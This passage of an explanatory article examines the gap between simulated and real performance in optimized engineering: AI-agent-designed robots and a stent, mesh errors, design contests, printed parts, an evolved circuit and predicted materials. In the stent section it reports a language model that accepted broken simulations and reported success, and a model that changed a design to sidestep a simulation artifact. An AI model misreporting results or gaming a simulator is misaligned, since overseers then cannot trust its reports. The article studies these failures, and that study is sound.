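The first version of the simulator used public data about the parts. The team built 15 robots that had passed in simulation and ran them 44 times on the real obstacles, but none crossed. Tyres gripped the boards less than they did in the simulator, long frames sagged, joints pulled apart, gears lifted out of mesh and loads shifted on slopes.

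Some of these errors, such as the excessive tyre grip, probably made most of the robots look better in simulation than they were. A shared error would not distort a ranking, but it matters when there is a pass mark. An agent that needs only a passing design has little reason to leave a wide margin, so a moderate error in every robot's favour can let them all pass in simulation and fail in reality. The 15 failures therefore don't show that the agents sought out the simulator's weak points.

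One of the agents, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, then improved the simulator. It first requested simple measurements. The team tilted a board until a brick slid off, at 23°, and hung bricks from joints until the joints gave way. In the simulator, a friction pin resisted a twist of 24.5 newton-millimetres, but the real figure was about 4.5.

Next, the agent compared videos of the real runs with simulations of the same robots and added effects that would explain the differences:

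| What happened on the real obstacle | What the agent added |
|---|---|
| The battery box came off on a steep ramp | Joints that release under overload or impact |
| The battery stack peeled off on the steps | Joints that peel apart gradually |
| The motor whined but the wheels never turned | Loosely built gears that slip |
| Motors ran at measurably different speeds under load | A battery supply that sags under load |
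| Cars tipped onto their free middle wheels over the gap | Free axles that rub under load |

The agent kept a change to the simulator only if the simulator then reproduced the outcomes in one set of videos and still matched those in a second set. The finished simulator predicted 35 of 38 runs correctly, including 9 of 10 in the second set. This test favors the simulator because the agent had also used the second set to choose which changes to keep.

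New designs gave a fairer test. Four agents (Opus 5.5, the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol) designed robots with the improved simulator, and the team built all 86 that passed. A robot counted as successful if it crossed at least once in up to three tries.

| Level | Passed in simulation | Crossed for real | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 30 | 77% |
| 2 | 28 | 19 | 68% |
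| 3 | 19 | 8 | 42% |
| All | 86 | 57 | 66% |

At levels 1 and 2 combined, 49 of 67 robots (73%) crossed. The change from 0 of 15 to 57 of 86 compares different robots, but that probably doesn't explain such a large improvement. Nehme and colleagues also applied the new simulator to 22 of the early robots, including the 15 failures. It gave the right outcome for 20, although the agent had used videos of those robots to fit the simulator.

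Many of the remaining failures came from problems that a simulation of a perfectly built robot cannot include, such as lopsided assembly, overly tight gears and parts that worked loose. Nobody had asked the agents to make the robots easy to build. A typical passing robot had 114 pieces, about 2.6 times the fewest used by any robot that solved the same task. When a robot that crossed is compared with a robot that failed, both chosen at random, the one that crossed has fewer pieces about two-thirds of the time. This suggests that ease of assembly was probably another unwritten requirement, although robots for harder obstacles may also need more pieces.

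### Redesign after a real failure

Each of the 18 failures at levels 1 and 2 went back to the agent that had designed the robot. The agent watched the videos and noted where the real run differed from the simulated one. It could then make a small change to its own copy of the simulator. An automatic check accepted the change only if the old robot now failed in simulation too. The agent then designed a new robot, which had to pass at least three of five simulations with randomly varied motors and starting positions.

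In one case, Opus 5.5 designed a robot with spoked wheels to cross a row of round bumps. In a video of the real robot, the wheels spun against a ridge. The agent lowered the simulator's friction coefficient for hard plastic on the bumps from 0.39 to 0.30, and the simulated robot got stuck too. The agent's next design had wheels shaped like rotating legs, driven through a slow, powerful worm gear, and it crossed the real bumps.

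After this round, 62 of the 67 robots (93%) crossed. That figure measures how well agents recover from a failure they have seen, on the same obstacle, not how often new designs would work.

Some of the increase may come simply from having a second attempt. The agents produced 17 replacements for the 18 failures, and 13 of them (76%) crossed. First designs at these levels crossed 73% of the time, so the replacements were about as reliable as designs by agents that had never seen a video. The failed tasks were probably harder than average, and if so, matching the earlier rate is an improvement. But no agent redesigned a robot without the video for comparison, so the value of the feedback is uncertain. Nehme and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of correcting the simulator from that of watching the failure.

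The team did not systematically test the robots from the tasks that put the agents under the strongest pressure to exploit the simulator. In these separate tasks, the agents had to make their robots as light or as fast as possible. Depending on the agent, the median robot weighed 52 to 70% as much as the agent's original design, or crossed in 22 to 58% of the time. These gains are only claimed, because the team tested just one of the robots on a real obstacle. That robot, a lightweight Sonnet 5.5 design, failed on a task that the agent's ordinary designs had not passed in simulation.

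The claims about speed have some indirect support. Among 48 robots that crossed both in simulation and in reality, the ranking by simulated time largely matched the ranking by real time, with a rank correlation of 0.78. However, those robots had only needed to pass, so the match may not hold for robots that the agents optimized for speed.

Physical testing took far more human effort than simulation. The agents ran 16,427 simulations of 12,774 different robots. The team built 135 robots by hand from about 13,000 pieces, which took an estimated 240 hours of assembly, repair and testing. Most of that time went into testing the designs for the benchmark. The 26 robots used to improve the simulator took only about 27 hours, and the improvements raised the success rate from zero to two in three.

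The agents needed the simulator, even though it was flawed. When the team asked language models for a design in a single reply, without a simulator or other feedback, none solved more than 2 of the 30 tasks. The four agents solved between 53% and 80% of the tasks, as judged in simulation, when they had 30 simulations per task and 30 more with a printed part if those failed.

### A stent checked in a fuller model

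It is harder to build a test object that goes inside a blood vessel. A stent is a small tubular scaffold that holds a narrowed vessel open. Doctors squeeze it onto a balloon, move it into place and inflate the balloon, which bends open the stent's zigzag struts. Magnesium stents dissolve in the body, but the metal tolerates less stretching than the alloys in permanent stents. The struts stretch most at their bends, called crowns.

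In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a stent with 60 crowns and about 1,650 adjustable dimensions. The agent had to reduce its score, the 90th percentile of the strains in the 60 crowns. Strain here measures how far the metal has permanently deformed. Within small tolerances, the stent had to stay as wide inside as the original and shorten no more when expanded. It also could not use more metal.

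Each simulation took about two hours, and each run could use up to 15 simulations, including one of the original stent. To keep the computing time manageable, the simulation covered only the stent's expansion. It left out the initial squeezing, the effect of bending the metal first one way and then the other, and the gradual growth of damage.

A design from the agent's early sessions had 25% less strain than the original in this reduced model. The team then had both stents recalculated in an existing model of the whole procedure, which the agent had never seen. In that model, the agent's design had 14% less strain, and its most strained crown had 24% less. The fuller model also tracks the tiny holes that form as metal starts to tear. At full expansion, porosity at the worst spot was 1.2% in the agent's design and 3.4% in the original, which Starostina and colleagues report as 63% less damage.

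The fuller model still showed a reduction in strain, but only a little over half of what was claimed. The omitted effect responsible for the difference is hard to identify because the two models also assume different magnesium alloys. The 14% also doesn't show what a corrected search could achieve. Nobody has tried a search using the fuller model, in which each run took 17 to 39 hours, so 15 runs in sequence would take about 11 to 24 days.

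The fuller model also showed drawbacks that the score did not reflect. The agent had spread the strain more evenly, so the worst spot improved but more of the metal had some damage. By full expansion, 8.6% of the metal had passed the porosity at which the holes begin to join, compared with 7.0% in the original. The new stent needed about 16% more force to squeeze onto the balloon, and some of its crowns touched when it was fully squeezed.

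Less damage does not necessarily make the stent safe, either. The holes at the worst spot began to join up at a diameter of 15.2 mm in the original and 16.1 mm in the new design, both short of the intended diameter of about 23 mm. The team had chosen an especially vulnerable alloy for this comparison, so a tougher one might do better.

In a later run, the agent started again from the original and reached a 32% reduction in the reduced model. The language model calls cost about $19. Nobody has tested this design in the fuller model.

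### Errors from the mesh

Each new stent design is divided into its own mesh of finite elements, so a design could score well because of how its mesh happened to divide it. To measure this effect, Starostina and colleagues made the struts of four successful designs a thousandth of a millimetre thinner, rebuilt the meshes and simulated the designs again. A change this small should have lowered the scores by about 0.0002.

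All four scores instead got worse, by 0.0008 to 0.0031. This is an example of the optimizer's curse, but the effect was small compared with the gain. The agent's best design improved the score from the original stent's 0.1604 to 0.1085, which became 0.1088 when the team rebuilt the design.

Compliance with the limits was less robust than the score. One of the four designs no longer met the limit on shortening after it was rebuilt. The best design clears the limit on inner diameter by only 0.003 mm, while rebuilding a design typically changes its diameter by about 0.005 mm. It still met every limit when rebuilt, but the model leaves out manufacturing errors, which could matter with such a small margin.

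Rebuilding reveals random variation between meshes of similar fineness, but a coarse mesh can also produce a consistent error. In the same study, Tosca, a conventional industrial optimizer, reshaped a hole in a plate to reduce the peak stress, using a mesh with 16 elements along a quarter of the hole's edge. Its best design had a peak stress of 95.5 megapascals on that mesh and 109.4 on a mesh with 96 elements there, because Tosca had made a sharp step in the edge that the coarse mesh could not resolve. Most of the gain was still real, since the original round hole had a peak stress of 171.6 megapascals on the finer mesh.

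When language models designed holes on a similarly coarse mesh, the mesh understated peak stresses by 4 to 10%, compared with 13% for Tosca. The smaller error does not show that agents are less prone to exploits, because these agents could change the hole only by adding smooth bumps and had been told that a finer mesh would decide the final score.

On a simpler problem, a single crown with four adjustable widths and positions, a conventional method appeared to reduce strain by 4.8%, but the reduction shrank to 0.4% with a finer mesh. The reductions that agents found on this problem changed by at most 1.5 percentage points.

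### Loopholes in the task and wrong set-ups

Starostina and colleagues closed some loopholes before the main run. In early trials, language models tended to lengthen the stent. When a longer stent loses the same number of millimetres, it shortens by a smaller percentage, so a percentage limit on shortening would have rewarded a change with no benefit. The team therefore set the limit in millimetres.

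In another trial, the prompt gave the original stent's results but replaced every physical term with a neutral name. The language model moved a link away from one of the points that hold the stent still in the simulation. These points create artificial strain in the nearby crowns, so the change avoided this flaw in the simulation but improved neither the stent nor its score. With the physical description restored, the language models proposed sensible changes to the struts.

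However, the agent's physical knowledge did not protect it from false results. Partway through a run, the team secretly swapped the results between similar crowns and asked the agent to continue. Across six designs, the agent named 18 crowns it expected to be the most strained. In the false results, 14 of these ranked among the five most strained crowns in their design, but in the true results only one did. The false results looked plausible, so this was a demanding test, but it suggests that an agent may not notice when a simulator is wrong about details.

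In all these experiments, people had written the simulation. To test what happens when language models write it instead, the team described a simple problem in plain language and had six models write the whole study. The task was to vary the width of a bar so that it would strain as little as possible when pulled, without adding metal or reducing the pulling force. The known answer is a bar of constant width.

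Five of the models wrote a working study in most of their sessions. The sixth, Qwen 3.5, did so in one of nine. In five others it never got the first simulation to run, partly because of a fault in how the system passed on error messages. In the remaining three, it accepted a simulation that ran but measured the wrong thing, and reported success. One simulation used a material that could not deform permanently, one had a pulling force of zero, and one produced no strain.

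The paper concludes that weaker language models accept wrong set-ups, but all three cases came from this one model. They still illustrate a failure that checks on the finished design could easily miss. For example, a bar with no strain gets a perfect score, and a finer mesh would give the same score. The remedy is to test the set-up on a case with a known answer before the search begins.

### Collections of anecdotes

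Researchers often share stories of exploits without recording how many searches went well. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 such stories from across machine learning. The scientists involved wrote 16 of them for the collection, and the rest come from papers, interviews and other public accounts.

In 2002 Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to connect transistors on a real circuit board. They wanted an oscillator, a circuit that would produce a steady signal at 25,000 cycles per second. They deliberately left out capacitors, the components that normally set the frequency. The algorithm found a circuit with a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit was working as a radio receiver, using the tracks on the board as an antenna and amplifying radio waves from nearby computers.

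No simulator was involved, so no physics was omitted. The loophole was in the test, which measured the signal for two thousandths of a second, only 50 cycles at the target frequency. The radio waves were steady enough over that time to earn a high score. Real tests can therefore have loopholes too. Nehme and colleagues' robots, for example, needed to cross only once in three tries.

Other surprising designs turned out to be sound. Dharna and colleagues mention quantum optics experiments, proposed by an algorithm, that researchers first dismissed as impossible and later validated. An engineer who rejected every absurd-looking design would have discarded these experiments along with the floating solar panels, so strangeness is a good reason to test a design rather than discard it.

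A well-documented anecdote can establish that a particular exploit is possible, how it worked and how somebody found it. Similar anecdotes from unrelated fields make it unlikely that the problem is limited to one kind of software. Both can help an engineer decide what to check.

Anecdotes cannot show how often exploits occur. Dharna and colleagues chose stories because they were surprising, which leaves out the many searches where nothing odd happened. Exploits that nobody noticed are missing too, so the collection could make the risk look higher or lower than it is. The researchers conclude that unexpected behaviour is commonplace in modern AI and that large language models can make the old failures worse. Both may be true, but establishing either would require counting all the searches, including the uneventful ones.

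The solar study has the same limitation, since it describes exploits without giving the share of searches that produced one. Nehme and colleagues built every robot that passed the crossing tasks in their improved simulator, so they can report that 29 of 86 failed. This rate applies to small plastic robots on ten obstacles, and it includes failures caused by assembly mistakes as well as simulator errors.

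## Optimized parts tested in the laboratory and used in service

Real load-bearing parts differ from their simulated versions, as the agents' plastic robots did. Topology optimization often produces shapes that are hard to machine, so engineers tend to 3D print them. Printed material is not the uniform solid that most optimizers assume, and laboratory tests suggest that this affects a part's strength far more than its stiffness.

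### How printed material differs from the model

A filament printer pushes melted plastic through a nozzle and lays it down as beads in layers, and the nozzle sets a minimum bead width. MIT's *Technique makes complex 3D printed parts more reliable* (2025) gives the example of a design with a layer 0.5 mm thick and a print head that can only produce layers of 1 mm. The part comes out warped, and the printer may deposit too much or too little plastic, making the weight wrong too.

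Neighbouring beads and layers also bond imperfectly. A printed part is usually stiffer and stronger along its beads than across them, a property called anisotropy. An optimizer that treats the material as equally strong in every direction may place a thin member where the load will pull the beads apart. Kundu and Zhang (2023) warn in *Additive manufacturing of stiff and strong structures by leveraging printing-induced strength anisotropy* that a finished part can then violate constraints that the design satisfied.

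Metal printers commonly spread thin layers of powder and melt the shape into each layer with a laser. Trapped gas or unmelted powder can leave pores, and partly melted grains roughen the surface. Both concentrate stress and give cracks a place to start. The metal also shrinks as it cools, so each new layer pulls on the cooler ones below. This leaves residual stress in the part even when it is unloaded, which can bend the part or reduce the load it can carry. At the workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Exploiting Advanced Manufacturing Capabilities* (2022), Alicia Kim of the University of California, San Diego, called for more fundamental research on predicting and managing roughness and porosity.

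### Stiffness and strength

In *Effects of infill patterns on the strength and stiffness*, Hmeidat, Brown and colleagues (2021) printed an optimized beam several times, changing only the infill pattern, the set of paths along which the beads fill the interior. The beam was the solution to a standard compliance problem, with supports at both ends and a load in the middle.

Stiffness varied by as much as 22% between infill patterns, and the load at failure by as much as 426%. If the 426% is relative to the weakest beam, the strongest carried more than five times as much. All the beams had the same optimized shape, so a model that ignored the infill would have given them the same score.

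Hmeidat and colleagues then simulated the beams layer by layer, using material properties they had measured in separate tests. This fuller model predicted stiffness accurately. It did not predict strength when combined with the simple rule that a beam fails once the stress at any point reaches the material's limit, but the computed stresses helped to identify where the beams would break. In every pattern that repeated from layer to layer, the cracks followed the boundaries between printed beads.

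Stiffness is easier to predict than strength because compliance depends on the deformation of the whole part, which a few weak spots barely change, while failure starts at the weakest spot. A part optimized only for compliance could therefore keep nearly all of its claimed gain in stiffness and still break early.

Weak spots matter even more under repeated loading. A common approximation for the number of load cycles that a metal part survives is

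N = C / Sᵐ

where S is the size of the repeated stress, and C and m depend on the material. With m = 5, a rough patch that raises the local stress by 20% cuts the life of the part to 1/1.2⁵, or 40%, of what it would otherwise be. The part's stiffness would hardly change. A test that loads a part once until it breaks, as Hmeidat and colleagues did, gives little information about this kind of failure, which is called fatigue.

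### Putting the printer into the search

Engineers can include a printer's limits in the optimization if they know them in advance. *Topology optimization with nozzle size restrictions for material extrusion-type additive manufacturing*, by Josephine Carstensen of MIT, made the width of the nozzle a constraint on the search. Carstensen and Hajin Kim-Tackowiak have since added the print head's direction of travel and the weak bonding that results. Their method uses extra variables to describe the centre of each bead and the weaker region where it joins the next, so the optimizer evaluates the material roughly as the printer will lay it down. The solution also determines the path of the print head.

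To test the method, the researchers printed simple lattices (flat, repeating patterns with pores of various sizes) and compared them with conventionally optimized patterns of the same densities. At densities below 70%, the conventional patterns deviated more from their intended performance. They also consistently received too much plastic. Carstensen says the model and the experiments now "align very well", but MIT gives no error percentages or numbers of specimens. The researchers still hope to improve the method at higher densities.

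This is evidence of a smaller gap between claimed and realized performance, but not necessarily of better performance. A conventional pattern that receives extra plastic might be both stiffer and heavier than predicted.

Kundu and Zhang did measure performance. Their optimizer chooses a part's shape and the direction of its beads together, balancing compliance against mass. It also checks every element against the Tsai–Wu criterion, a failure rule with separate strengths along the beads, across them and in shear. Suppose a plastic can withstand 40 megapascals along its beads and 20 across them. A pull of 30 megapascals is 75% of the strength along the beads but 150% of the strength across them. A conventional rule with a single limit of 40 megapascals would allow that pull in both directions.

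In the best cases, their structures tested 37% stiffer and 100% stronger for their mass than more conventionally made ones. The optimizer achieved this by aligning the beads with the stress paths and changing the shape where stress was concentrated. The search was slow, taking about 14 hours for 1,350 rounds.

Kundu and Zhang found an improvement by comparing one built part with another. In the recalculated trusses and mechanisms, corrections always reduced computed performance, but the comparison there was with the original design's predicted performance. These results are consistent because a corrected design can perform worse than the original was predicted to and still perform much better than the original actually does.

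Some optimized parts work in the laboratory without such a correction. Physics Today's *Validating topology optimization for acoustics* (2016) describes a test at the Technical University of Denmark, where researchers optimized one wall of an 18 by 9 cm cavity to make a single tone from a loudspeaker as quiet as possible in one small square. They printed the wall and mapped the sound with a microphone, and the loud and quiet places were close to where the model had predicted.

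However, the researchers had precisely controlled the temperature and humidity. Near room temperature, the wavelength of a tone grows by about 0.17% for each degree Celsius, so the cavity would gradually go out of tune as the room warmed. The measurements also showed that future calculations should allow for energy losses in the air and for manufacturing errors.

### The GE bracket contest

In 2013 GE and GrabCAD, an online community of engineers, invited the public to redesign a titanium bracket for lifting jet engines. The goal was to make it 30% lighter while preserving properties such as stiffness. They received nearly 700 entries from 56 countries.

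The rules in GrabCAD's *GE jet engine bracket challenge* listed four loads, applied one at a time: 8,000 pounds upward, 8,500 pounds outward, 9,500 pounds at 42° from vertical, and a twist of 5,000 inch-pounds. The stress had to stay below 131,000 pounds per square inch (903 megapascals), the level at which the titanium was assumed to deform permanently. The new bracket also had to fit inside the old one's outline and have walls at least 1.27 mm thick. The lightest designs that met all the criteria would win.

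GE printed ten finalists in a titanium alloy and loaded them in a testing machine. One failed under the straight loads of 8,000 to 9,500 pounds, and the other nine went on to the twisting test, according to GE (2013). The winner, by the Indonesian engineer M Arie Kurniawan, weighed 327 grams, 84% less than the original's 2,033 grams.

A press release from GE (2013) also says that the tests continued until parts failed, but neither announcement gives a failure load for any of the ten brackets, a reason for the one failure or the results of the twisting test. Without failure loads, nobody can compare the measured strengths with the predicted ones. Eight designs won prizes, but the rules had set that number in advance, so it doesn't show how many passed. Ten brackets are also too few to establish a reliable failure rate, because one failure in ten is statistically compatible with a true rate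 anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

After the finalists were chosen, GrabCAD's organizer promised a table of their weights and simulation results. GrabCAD's *And the winners are* also promised more information after the physical tests. Entrants were still asking for detailed feedback in 2014.

### Whose gain was it?

Kurniawan based his bracket on the H-beam, a standard shape in construction, although the contest is often used as an example of what optimization can do. *SimJEB* (Whalen, Beyene and Mueller, 2021) describes the entries as hand-designed, but many designers started from a topology optimization. For ten who named their software or algorithm, *GE Jet Engine Bracket Challenge* (Morgan, Levatti and colleagues, 2014) reports final weights between 13% and 61% of the original.

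The baseline was also easy to beat. About 70% of entries weighed no more than 40% of the original, even though more than a quarter of the entrants with a known background were students. Not all of these designs would have passed GE's checks, but the large share of light entries suggests that the old bracket was much stronger than the four loads required. It may have been heavy because it was designed for conventional machining or met requirements that the contest omitted.

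Morgan and colleagues also ran their own topology optimization with all four loads. The result weighed about 8% of the original, but the stresses they calculated near the pin hole and the rear bolt holes were well above the limit. An entry with almost the same layout satisfied all the loads at 29% of the original weight, partly because a flat section at its base lowered the stress around the bolts. A finalist with a similar but more compact shape, with a lower top and sturdier legs at the bolt holes, weighed 18% of the original weight.

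These two designs save 71% and 82%, which is 77% and 89% of the saving in the 8% layout. These shares are a rough measure, because different people made the designs and any engineer would expect to rework the 8% layout. They also correct only for excessive stress under the four loads in the rules.

Manufacturing can also reduce the saving. One of the ten finalists had hollow legs, with openings to let loose powder out. Morgan and colleagues noticed that the inside of its front leg was so close to horizontal that it might need support during printing. Nobody could remove this support afterwards, so it would add weight and change the stresses in the leg. The original design accounted for neither effect.

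### Requirements missing from the contest

The four loads represented lifting and transporting an engine, but the bracket also stays on the engine in flight. The rules set no requirement for vibration or for how many times the bracket must carry its load. They specified a service temperature of 75 °F (24 °C). They listed long-term durability only among the "other considerations" for the judges, without a pass mark.

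The first version of the rules included a dynamic load of 6G and an engine weight of 4,500 pounds. Together these imply a force of 27,000 pounds, more than three times the upward load in the final rules. GE removed both figures after questions from entrants and said there should be no dynamic load. The original line may have been a mistake, so its removal does not prove that the bracket needed to withstand such a force.

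GE also set no limit on how far the bracket could bend, although its stated goal was to preserve stiffness. One entrant calculated that the pin moved 0.25 mm in the original bracket. He feared that in a design optimized for low weight, it could move more than 8 mm before anything broke.

GE let each entrant choose the safety factor, the ratio of a part's strength to its expected stress. One team reported a 480-gram bracket with a peak stress of 116,000 pounds per square inch, which left a 13% margin for pores, rough surfaces, simulation errors and unexpected loads. A team that accepted no margin could have submitted a lighter bracket and ranked higher.

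Entrants also got very different stresses depending on which surfaces they held fixed in their simulations, and they repeatedly asked which ones GE would hold fixed. One warned that if simulation alone decided the prizes, "we'll all just design to beat simulation". The ten physical tests partly guarded against this, but only for the loads in the rules.

Whalen and colleagues later simulated 381 of the entries to create a public dataset for training surrogates, but they used the same four static loads and so left out the same requirements. Their average mesh element was 2 mm wide, more than the minimum wall thickness, and they note that a better mesh would make the predicted stresses more accurate.

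Meeting the missing requirements could add a lot of weight without eliminating the saving. If it doubled the weight of Kurniawan's bracket to 654 grams, the saving would fall from 1,706 to 1,379 grams, or 81% of the original saving. The bracket would have to become more than four times as heavy to miss GE's original 30% target. The corrected weight is unknown because GE has not published a redesign for vibration and repeated loads.

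### Bolts in a second bracket contest

Alcoa ran a similar contest for a bracket that holds a bearing in an airplane. Some entrants modeled the edges of the bolt holes as perfectly fixed, but a real bolted joint flexes slightly, by an amount that depends on how tightly the bolts clamp it. Prachumsri explains in *And the winners are* that the fixed edges produced incorrect stresses.

Alcoa's engineers corrected this with a standard model that included the bolts, their clamping force, the bearing and the base. They simulated more than 150 of the designs in order of weight, starting with the lightest. GrabCAD's *Behind the Scenes with Alcoa Fastening Systems & Rings* (2016) describes the tests that followed. The engineers selected ten designs, printed two steel copies of each of the five lightest, and measured the parts. All had deformed slightly, presumably because of heat during printing.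 The engineers pushed one copy of each design sideways with 1,250 pounds to measure how far it moved, and loaded the other vertically until it broke.

| Place | Weight (g) | Load at failure (lb) | Load per gram (lb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 221 | 4,968 | 22.5 |
| Second | 285 | 6,181 | 21.7 |
| Third | 254 | 4,974 | 19.6 |

The winner beat the runner-up by 4%. Alcoa broke only one copy of each design, and filament-printed beams of the same shape can differ greatly in strength, so the top two might swap places in another batch. Alcoa did not publish predicted failure loads beside the measured ones, so the results show which brackets were strong but not how accurate the corrected model was. The contest did not include repeated loading either. Alcoa planned to refine the winning design, then print many samples for the endurance tests needed for flight certification.

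### A door bracket in service

A printed GE bracket reached airliners, though it was a different one from the bracket in the contest. In 2018 the US Federal Aviation Administration approved it for the GEnx-2B, the engine of the Boeing 747-8. It is part of the system that opens the covers around the engine's fan so that mechanics can reach the fan on the ground. *GE Additive and GE Aviation Receive FAA Approval* reports a weight saving of about 10%.

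The 84% and 10% savings come from two brackets with different jobs, loads, materials and baselines, so the difference between them does not measure the effect of certification. The old door bracket may have been closer to the lightest possible design. GE also changed the door bracket's alloy from a nickel-based one to a cobalt-chromium one, so the 10% is not purely the effect of a new shape. The announcement credits an improved design made possible by 3D printing but does not mention topology optimization.

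Lower weight was only one of the benefits. Machining the old bracket from a solid block had wasted about half of the metal, and GE expected printing to reduce this waste by about 90%. It also expected to lower its costs by making the bracket in its own factory, where one print run yields the four brackets that an aircraft needs. The project took less than ten months from design to production.

To show how much weight certification adds to an optimized part, a company would need to publish the weights of the first optimized concept and the approved part, both compared with the same baseline. GE announced only the final weight saving for the door bracket.

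Certification is particularly difficult for printed parts made in small numbers. The strength of printed material depends on how a factory prints it, so engineers need many test pieces to establish what strength they can rely on. Taylor (2016) points out that a full programme of the kind used for composite aircraft structures needs thousands of test pieces, which is too expensive for a part with a short production run. The standard methods for calculating safety margins also rely on assumptions that hold less well for complicated shapes. An engineer who can't afford the tests might add material instead, which would reduce the saving even if the optimizer's model was correct.

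Inspection is another obstacle. Participants at the National Academies workshop heard that some optimized parts have thousands of geometric features, far more than existing tools can measure. Haydn Wadley of the University of Virginia said there that it was still not possible to go from an optimized design to a manufactured product. A printed redesign can pass certification, as the door bracket did, but Ryan Watkins reported that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had struggled to get printed parts into its flight designs.

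### Failures that companies do not publish

Christopher Spadaccini of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told the same workshop that many production partners prefer not to save data from their printing processes, because the data could make them liable for later failures. Dianne Chong, a retired Boeing researcher, said companies may also fear data theft. If a company keeps no record of how it made a part, engineers outside the company cannot learn from the part's failure.

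The contests had a milder form of the same problem. Alcoa tested five designs until they broke but announced failure loads only for the three winners. Since it ranked the designs by strength-to-weight ratio, the missing results are for the two worst designs. GE reported that one of its ten brackets failed, which is more useful than a list of winners, but it didn't identify the bracket or explain why it failed.

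Suppose ten companies each correct an optimized part, and the remaining savings are spread evenly from 0 to 60%, with an average of 30%. If only the five companies with the largest savings publish, their average will be about 45%, even if every published measurement is accurate. Publication selects the best results much as an optimizer selects the best scores, and the remedy is similar, which is to count all the attempts, as Nehme and colleagues did with their robots.

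The bias can also work against optimized parts, because researchers who want to demonstrate a new correction have a reason to choose examples where the uncorrected design performs badly. Kundu and Zhang's largest gains, for instance, come from structures they chose for being sensitive to stress. Results selected in either way don't represent a typical part.

### A circuit evolved on a real chip

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997) describes an experiment in which Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex tested an electronic circuit on real hardware from the start. He found that the hardware had peculiarities of its own, even though testing this way would seem to avoid omitted effects.

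Thompson used a chip whose cells and connections a user can reconfigure by loading a string of bits. He let the search use a corner of 10 by 10 cells, which took 1,800 bits to describe. The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000 by outputting a steady high voltage for one and a steady low voltage for the other. Thompson provided no clock, the regular signal that digital circuits normally use to measure time. Each cell responds within billionths of a second, about 100,000 times faster than the tones change, so a designer would not expect a hundred cells to do this unaided.

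An evolutionary algorithm started with 50 random strings. It loaded each string onto the chip, played ten half-second bursts of sound and scored the output. The best strings then produced the next generation through recombination and random changes. After two to three weeks and 5,000 generations, the chip had a circuit that distinguished the tones perfectly.

Thompson then fixed the cells' outputs one at a time to find which cells the circuit did not need. Most made no difference. But a few cells affected the performance even though no connection led from them to the output. They must have influenced the others through some physical effect that a normal circuit diagram leaves out, perhaps through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

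In the preceding simulations and contests, the optimizer's model omitted effects that later made designs fail. This circuit relied on effects that were missing only from the usual digital description of the chip. A designer searching in a simulator based on that description could not have found the circuit.

The circuit also performed worse when Thompson loaded it into another part of the same chip, although about 100 more generations restored its performance. It worked reliably across the range of about 10 °C that the chip had experienced during the search, but deteriorated outside it. The search had tested circuits under real physics, but only on one small area of silicon and in one laboratory's conditions, so the score did not reward a circuit for working on another chip or in a colder room.

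As a correction, Thompson proposed testing each candidate circuit under widely varying conditions, so that it cannot score well by relying on just one of them. The approach resembles Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's set of occasional loads. In *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998), he tried it with several chips at different temperatures and reported encouraging preliminary results.

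## Attempts to make predicted materials

Thompson's circuit deteriorated outside the 10 °C range in which it had evolved. The temperature difference is far larger for predicted crystals, because databases give their stability at absolute zero and chemists then try to make them at 1,000 °C or more. When chemists attempted the crystals on lists of such predictions, the share that formed ranged from none to nearly all. The lists differed in quality, but the chemists also disagreed about what counts as a success.

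### Thirty-four compounds in an arc furnace

In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 ternary (three-element) compounds chosen from three large databases: the Materials Project, the Open Quantum Materials Database (OQMD) and Alexandria. All 34 were on or near the convex hull. A prediction counted as a success only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before.

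The team melted the pure elements together with an electric arc under argon, then turned each metal button over and remelted it several times. Arc melting is fast and inexpensive, but the button cools quickly, which gives the atoms little time to settle into an orderly pattern, so the team also held eight of the samples at 1,000 °C for a week.

To find out what had formed, they used X-ray diffraction. Layers of atoms in a crystal reflect X-rays at angles that depend on the spacing between the layers, so each structure produces its own pattern of lines. Researchers calculate the pattern that a proposed structure would produce, then adjust the structure until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. When two elements occupy separate sites in a regular arrangement, the pattern usually has a few extra lines that are absent if the elements are mixed at random.

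| What formed | Number of targets |
|---|---|
| A structure predicted to be on the hull | 6 |
| Another ordered structure of the same composition, above the hull | 2 |
| A disordered version of the predicted structure | 10 |
| Another disordered alloy | 1 |
| A mixture of other phases | 11 |
| Unidentified phases, but not the predicted structure | 4 |

Eight targets gave the predicted structure or a close relative. Chemists had already made three of these (YSnCu, ScCrC₂ and YCoSi), but the team learned this only from a later literature search. A 1974 paper had listed the composition of a fourth, YCoSi₃, without its structure. The composition of YAl₃Cu₂ was new, but the same three elements were known to form this type of structure in other proportions. That leaves GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si as new compounds by the strict standard.

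The true number of ordered compounds could be as high as 11. Iron and cobalt atoms differ by only one electron, so they are hard to tell apart with X-rays. In Al₈FeCo₇ and Al₄FeCo₃, the extra lines from an ordered arrangement would be at most 0.04% as intense as the strongest line. Ordered and disordered models fit the data equally well for these two compounds and for Al₂MnAu₆. Di Gianluca and colleagues classed all three as disordered but say that each could have the predicted structure.

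The results also depended on how the team had chosen the targets. Ten came from combinations of elements with no reported ternary compound, and none of these formed. Another 16 came from combinations with exactly one, and three of these formed, which were the three new compounds. The last eight came from a list already screened for a low risk of disorder. Five of these formed, the highest success rate of the three groups, but none was entirely new. They were the three known compounds plus YCoSi₃ and YAl₃Cu₂.

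### Why heat favours disorder

Hf₂MoIr illustrates the problem. In the predicted crystal, molybdenum and iridium each have their own sites. This arrangement has a low energy, but there are vastly more ways to scatter the two elements over the same sites at random. As in the invented alloy of A and X, random mixing therefore lowers the free energy by an amount that grows with temperature. The formula is

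F = E − TS

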